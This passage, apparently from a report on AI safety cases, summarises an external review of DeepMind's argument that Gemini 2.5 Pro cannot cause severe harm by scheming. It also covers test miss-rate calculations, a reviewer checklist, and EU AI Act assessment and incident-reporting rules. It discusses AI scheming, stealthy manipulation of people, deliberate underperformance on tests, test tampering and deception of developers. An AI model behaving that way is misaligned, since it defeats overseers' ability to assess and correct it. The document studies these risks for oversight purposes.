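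After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave suggested that engineers might write "unsafety cases" to try to show that a system is dangerous. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence and others considered a similar idea, the "risk case", and rejected it. But outside reviewers can still argue against a system's safety, as one group did for an AI model in 2026.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

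Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six reviewers from the nonprofit SaferAI, the AI governance taskforce of Arcadia Impact, and City St George's, University of London assessed that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026. Each worked about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft.

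The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, so they would not influence one another. They then mapped the system, listed ways it could cause severe harm, and weighed DeepMind's evidence. Following Leveson's advice, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

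DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about its own circumstances and can use them. A model that lacked either one would be safe in this respect. DeepMind also argued that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have the abilities it would need.

In the first step, DeepMind compared the model with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this, and they gave counter-examples in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the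 trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The reviewers set that threshold themselves because DeepMind had not defined one. Both cases were accidents, so although they show that one approved change can do enormous damage, they don't show how easily someone could do so deliberately without being caught.

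The evidence for the second step was narrower than it looked. DeepMind had run 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine of them checked much the same thing, whether the model realised it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. In one of the tests that counted against it, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. DeepMind also could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

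The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model could not reliably do these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. The tests examined the language model by itself, one of 11 components in the reviewers' map of the system. The others included memory, tools, monitoring software and human supervisors. A model that keeps notes between sessions might gradually learn things about its surroundings that it could not learn in a single test.

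The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a decision to deploy a model, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had published it as research. If it was research, DeepMind had less reason to include the full list of hazards and risk targets that the reviewers found missing. The overlap between the tests is a weakness either way. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument, and said the argument's gaps reflected the state of the field.

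The review took three months, but the reviewers had listed many of these problems after their first reading, especially those reviewers with experience of AI testing and safety assurance. A developer could therefore learn a lot by having experienced outsiders spend a few days on its safety case before paying for a full review.

### Why test results are not enough for a deployment decision

In a counter-case that applies well beyond DeepMind, the reviewers argue that product tests alone, however good, cannot justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. Safety engineers typically want the probability of a failure that severe to be around one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

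Test results also depend on the organisation behind them. The developer has to control changes to the model after the test, and make sure the test software works and the model has not tampered with it. Someone needs the authority to stop a release, and staff must be competent and free to report mistakes. For example, even a perfect test of Anthropic's bioweapon filters would not have helped while the filters were off for contractors.

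Feakins and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI safety cases in general. They think too many amount to a report that the developer looked for problems in the finished model and found none. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at the engines are only one part of the argument for its safety. An AI developer could likewise explain what it did during training to keep a model from learning how to make weapons.

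Evidence about an organisation can also mislead, as the assessment of PIP's quality system did. Combining the two kinds of evidence helps because they tend to fail for different reasons. A chemical test of an implant from PIP's production line could have revealed what its paperwork hid.

### What a pass proves

A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, which leaves the person deciding on a release to work out how far to believe it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends expressing that belief as a probability. For a single test, the calculation needs three numbers: the chance *h* that the model has a serious hazard before the test, the miss rate *m*, and the share *s* of safe models that pass. Then

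chance of a hazard after a pass = (h × m) ÷ (h × m + (1 − h) × s)

Suppose that 10% of new models have a serious hazard, and that a test passes 95% of safe models. Of 10,000 models, 1,000 are hazardous and 9,000 are safe. If the test misses 25% of the hazardous models, then 250 hazardous models and 8,550 safe ones pass, so 2.8% of the models that pass are hazardous. If it misses 80%, then 8.6% of the models that pass are hazardous, only slightly less than the 10% before testing.

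| Evidence | Hazardous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| One test, miss rate 25% | 250 | 8,550 | 2.8% |
| One test, miss rate 80% | 800 | 8,550 | 8.6% |
| One test, miss rate 95% | 950 | 8,550 | 10% |
| Two tests, each with a miss rate of 25% and independent errors | 63 | 8,123 | 0.8% |
| Two tests, the second missing 90% of the hazards that the first missed | 225 | 8,123 | 2.7% |

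A test with a 95% miss rate passes 95% of hazardous models. If it also passes 95% of safe models, a pass is no evidence that a model is safe, which is a numerical example of probative blindness.

A second test cuts the chance of a hazard from 2.8% to 0.8% if its errors are independent of the first test's, but only to 2.7% if it has nearly the same blind spots. Tests could share blind spots if they use the same kind of prompt, or if the model recognises both as tests. DeepMind's nine similar tests of situational awareness may therefore have provided little more evidence than one test would.

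### Where the numbers could come from

Developers could estimate a miss rate by planting hazards. They would train some copies of a model to have a known fault, mix these with normal copies, and give them all to testers who do not know which is which. The share of faulty copies that pass is the miss rate for that fault. The estimate would be rough because planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The re-checks in Gujarat avoided this problem because the pollution was real. If an AI test had the same miss rates as Gujarat's auditors and the other two numbers stayed the same, the chance of a hazard after a pass would be 7.1% under the old system and 1.6% under the reformed one.

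The share of safe models that pass is also hard to measure, because nobody has a set of models known to be safe. Investigating each failed test to see whether the hazard was real would at least show how many of the failures were false alarms.

An analyst could estimate the chance of a hazard before the test from how earlier releases turned out, but there is little data. For the GPT-4o updates, the estimate ranged from about 1% to 72%. If the test misses a hazard 25% of the time, that range alone means the chance of a hazard after a pass could be anywhere from 0.3% to 40%.

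Expert opinion is the usual substitute for data. Rae and Alexander (2017) note in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that people are more confident in a safety analysis when it uses several experts and a formal method to combine their estimates, but question whether that confidence is justified. DeepMind's reviewers tried weighing the evidence formally but reported no probabilities, because the inputs were "highly subjective" and the tests overlapped.

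For AI models, all three inputs are therefore currently guesses. The formula can still show what someone must believe to accept a safety claim. A developer who starts from a 10% chance of a hazard and wants less than 1% after a single clean test must believe that the test misses fewer than about 9% of hazards. A reviewer can then ask what supports that belief.

### A checklist for reviewers

The order of these questions matters, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

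1. Which version and setting does the safety case cover? Compare the model, tools, filters and users in the case with those in the planned release. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers may change a model without telling the businesses that use it. If the pharmacy's supplier did so last week, the 3,000 test conversations are evidence about a different chatbot, and the review should stop until someone repeats them.

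2. Which hazards does it exclude? List the ways the system could hurt someone before reading the developer's list, then compare the two. The pharmacy's case deals only with dangerous doses. A chatbot that tells a customer with chest pain to rest at home could satisfy every claim in it.

3. Could each piece of evidence have come out otherwise? Ask what result a hazardous system would have produced, and disregard any test that it would have passed just as easily. Also ask for a list of every test, which might have exposed Arconic's failed fire test.

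4. Which blind spots do the tests share? Group together tests that use the same method, the same source of prompts or the same model as a grader, and give each group little more weight than a single test. Then look for evidence of a different kind, such as records of how the developer controls changes.

5. Which results in use would void the case? The blog Safe Autonomy describes safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. If the measurement crosses its limit, the claim is false. The developer should set the limits before release and have someone collect the data. If the pharmacy's main claim is true, the chance of two or more dangerous doses in the first 1,000 conversations about doses is less than 1 in 200. The pharmacy could therefore commit in advance to switching off the chatbot if its pharmacists find two.

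## Deciding who assesses AI systems and what happens when an assessment proves wrong

The pharmacy chain could work through that checklist itself, hire an outside reviewer or submit its safety case to a government office. Lawmakers who regulate AI must choose among the same options, and also decide who picks and pays an outside assessor, how long an approval lasts, and who can order a correction if the approval proves wrong. The EU settled all these questions in its AI Act of 2024, but amended the Act in July 2026, before most of the rules on high-risk systems had taken effect.

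### Self-assessment, private auditors and public bodies

A developer knows its own system best and can repeat its tests after every update, which an outsider could hardly do for software that changes weekly. Private auditors have less reason to want the system to pass, provided they don't depend on the client, and they can examine confidential material. Public bodies have no client to lose and can demand documents by law. They can also compare applications from rival companies, which is how the FDA noticed copied toxicity data, but they need staff, and the FDA doesn't have enough.

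The AI Act relies mostly on self-assessment. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, or built into certain regulated products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed these requirements by 16 months for sensitive uses and by a year for products.

| AI system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
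|---|---|---|
| Used in areas such as hiring, education, essential services, policing or the courts | The provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric, such as face recognition, and built fully to harmonised standards or the EU's own common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
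| Safety component of a product that needs outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |

When the EU AI Act was still a draft, *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) called for stronger safeguards on internal checks and for verifiable criteria. The final Act still leaves seven of its eight sensitive areas to internal checks, and the legal text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* provides for no notified body in any of the seven.

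The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that, for biometric systems, the choice of assessor depends on whether the provider follows harmonised standards. A provider that does gets the same presumption of conformity as a toymaker and may also assess the system itself. No outsider then has to examine the system, even if the standard overlooks a hazard. An outsider who tested only against it might also miss the hazard, as happened with the portable gas cooker, but one who looked beyond the standard would have a chance to notice.

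The rules for products have a different weakness. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that an AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires outside assessment. Lawmakers mostly wrote those product laws without AI in mind. Most custom-made medical devices, for example, need no outside assessment, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to any software they include, even if it informs life-or-death decisions. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which oversees outside assessors, but anyone can check this gap in the legal text.

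The 2026 amendment did fix another problem they had found. Under the original Act, an assessor could sometimes approve a product containing AI without examining how the developer managed quality. The Commission's first proposal would have let assessors in some cases audit the organisation without examining the AI system. The final text requires them to check both the organisation and the system. PIP's breast implants show why examining the product matters, since TÜV audited the company's quality system but never examined the gel.

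Product records cannot show whether private or public assessors miss fewer hazards. FDA reviewers and European notified bodies check different products against different rules, and neither group publishes how many hazards it stops. The certification industry's survey of appliances is too weak to show whether either group misses fewer hazards than manufacturers that assess their own products.

### Who picks and pays the assessor

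A developer that chooses its own assessor can look for one that understands its technology and is available when the product is ready. Competition among assessors also keeps fees down, and taxpayers pay nothing. But an assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's pollution auditors were under the old system.

The AI Act normally lets the provider choose any notified body. But when police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

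The 2026 amendment added the second exception, for systems supervised by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on advanced models. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks). If such a system needs outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts a notified body to do the work on its behalf. The Commission can take the job away if the work is inadequate. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

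The behavioural experiment on social audits provides some support for this arrangement because it linked leniency to the supplier's choice of auditor and not to payment alone. But the new rule will affect few systems, because it excludes AI in regulated products, and among the sensitive uses only biometric systems ever need a notified body.

Brundage and colleagues propose wider safeguards in their January 2026 plan for auditing the developers of the most advanced models. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before taking a job at a developer. Brundage and colleagues call only for urgent work on alternative ways to pay auditors, so they leave undecided whether to adopt central payment, one of the main features of the Gujarat reform.

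Assigning auditors at random would be difficult while so few are competent to examine an advanced model. In Italy, random assignment worked better where auditors had more expertise. Re-checking a sample of an auditor's tests takes fewer people. If an auditor has softened the results of five tests and a second team repeats a random fifth of all the auditor's tests, the team has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of repeating at least one of those five.

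Brundage and colleagues suggest that an "auditor of auditors" could hold audit firms to account, for example by revoking their accreditation. They model this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Similarly, under the AI Act, an authority that restricts or withdraws an assessor's designation as a notified body must make the assessor suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

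### Approval that lasts or lapses

Permanent approval suits a product that stays the same. A kettle design that passed last year will pass again if the factory has changed nothing, so a new assessment would add cost and reveal little. Approval that expires makes more sense for software, which can change within days of its test, and for products whose hazards show up only in use.

Certificates from notified bodies last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for sensitive uses, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. The legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates* allows extensions only after a re-assessment. Systems that providers assess themselves have no such certificate to expire. Both kinds of system need a new assessment after a substantial modification, but the provider is usually the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

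These periods are long for AI. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and a single Waymo release introduced the school-bus fault. In practice, the rule on modifications will provide the protection, not the expiry date.

Systems already on the market get even more time. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the high-risk requirements begin to apply, it can keep selling that model without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption spares providers the cost of re-assessing systems that already work, but it also gives companies an incentive to launch before the deadline and describe later changes as minor.

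Lee and colleagues, who studied recalls of AI medical devices, suggest a stricter approach in which a device's clearance would lapse unless its maker supplied data confirming that it works. In their data, about two-fifths of the devices recalled within five years of clearance were first recalled before even a one-year clearance would have expired, and all of them before a five-year clearance would have. Regulators would therefore need the first data within months.

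Makers might object that a lapse in clearance could take a useful device away from patients only because a small company could not afford another study. To address this, a regulator could stop new sales but let hospitals keep the devices they have, unless there was a sign of danger. Nobody has yet shown that time-limited clearance reduces harm. The recall evidence supports collecting data early, but it doesn't show whether the threat of a lapse is the best way to get that data.

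Brundage and colleagues would have audit findings expire in response to events as well as on set dates. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically if one of them failed. For example, a finding that Anthropic's bioweapon filters protected its models could have assumed that the filters were on for every user, which was not true of contractors. Findings can lapse on time only if their assumptions are monitored, so the plan also calls for continuous automated checks.

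### Who can order a correction or withdrawal

Developers can usually act fastest, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o within days. The argument for giving an authority the power to intervene is that companies sometimes do too little, as the maker of the silicone breathing tubes did.

Under the AI Act, a notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw its certificate. National authorities have stronger powers. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, if they find that a system presenting a risk breaks the rules, they can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator does too little, they can restrict or ban the system.

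An authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The European Commission's *Article 82* then requires the authority to make the operator remove the risk from every affected system the operator has made available in the EU. The authority informs the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified. Without such a power, a company could defend a dangerous system by citing its certificate.

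Evidence from products strongly supports this power. Manufacturers file most American vehicle recalls because of safety defects, and an authority that could only enforce standards would have had no clear grounds to act on many of them.

Enforcement may be too slow. If a national authority suspects a violation in a system the AI Office supervises, it has to ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The office can act sooner and can order a recall. Its decisions on violations will be public and will name the company. AI now lacks a record of missed hazards, and these decisions could become part of one.

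### Reporting incidents

An authority can use these powers only if it learns about the hazard. The AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that these include malfunctions that lead only indirectly to a death or serious harm. The reporting deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, according to Latham & Watkins, another law firm. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73* states that once the authority is notified, it has seven days to take appropriate measures.

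Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. They can show that they meet this and other duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, but unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not create a presumption of compliance. California and New York have their own laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models.

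| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most widespread cases | Little practical effect until the high-risk requirements apply |
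| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, but also some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
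| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. California and New York can fine a developer that breaks their rules, but those rules give them no power to recall a model.

The code also asks developers to bring in independent evaluators. A developer can skip this if it shows that its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exception works much like the FDA's 510(k) route and has the same weakness.

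Most of these duties begin only after someone has been harmed. But American carmakers must report a safety defect even if it has hurt nobody, which is why Waymo's school-bus fault is on record. Claude's intrusions into real companies probably would not have met California's definition of a reportable incident, since they caused no injuries. California also keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, so outsiders won't be able to match an incident to a model and its safety conclusion. The evidence from products clearly shows that requiring companies to report hazards produces a much more useful record than requiring them to report injuries.

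### Graded audits and the objections to them

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence an audit justifies, using four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 2, auditors need more access to confidential information and assess the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

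PIP and Arconic both deceived assessors who relied on what the companies showed them, and a level 1 audit would have the same weakness. The product evidence therefore favours moving quickly to level 2, though it can't show whether level 2 would expose a company determined to cheat.

One objection to deep audits is their cost. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took roughly 80 working days in all. That is little for a company that trains frontier models but could be a lot for a small firm selling hiring software, so it makes sense to reserve deep audits for the most advanced developers. Several of the plan's co-authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, which could benefit from more demand for audits, so their estimates of what audits achieve deserve the same scrutiny as the certification industry's survey of appliances.

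Audits can also delay a release. METR ran its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in ten business days, but a full audit of a company would take much longer. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and reviews of new releases and serious incidents as they happen. An auditor who already knows the company could then focus on what has changed.

The shortage of assessors is harder to address, and it has already delayed the AI Act. A document published by the Council of the European Union lists missing standards and delays in designating assessment bodies among the problems that led to the amendment. In response, the EU will let existing notified bodies for products assess AI as well, provided they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This will add assessors sooner than setting up new bodies would. But a body that knows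 lifts may know little about machine learning, so each designation will specify which types of AI the body may assess.

Developers also have good reasons for secrecy, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Under the plan, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, and the public would get a summary. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors on similar terms. But readers of the summary would have to trust the auditor, so it would matter more who chose and paid them.

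A certificate can make people less careful. Shoppers who see a CE mark often assume that someone independent has tested the product, and customers could misread an AI audit's assurance level in the same way. The level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, not how safe the system is, so even a level 4 audit could conclude that a model is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, level, conclusions and reasoning. Auditors could further reduce the risk of misreading by listing beside the level the hazards they did not examine and the changes that would void their findings.
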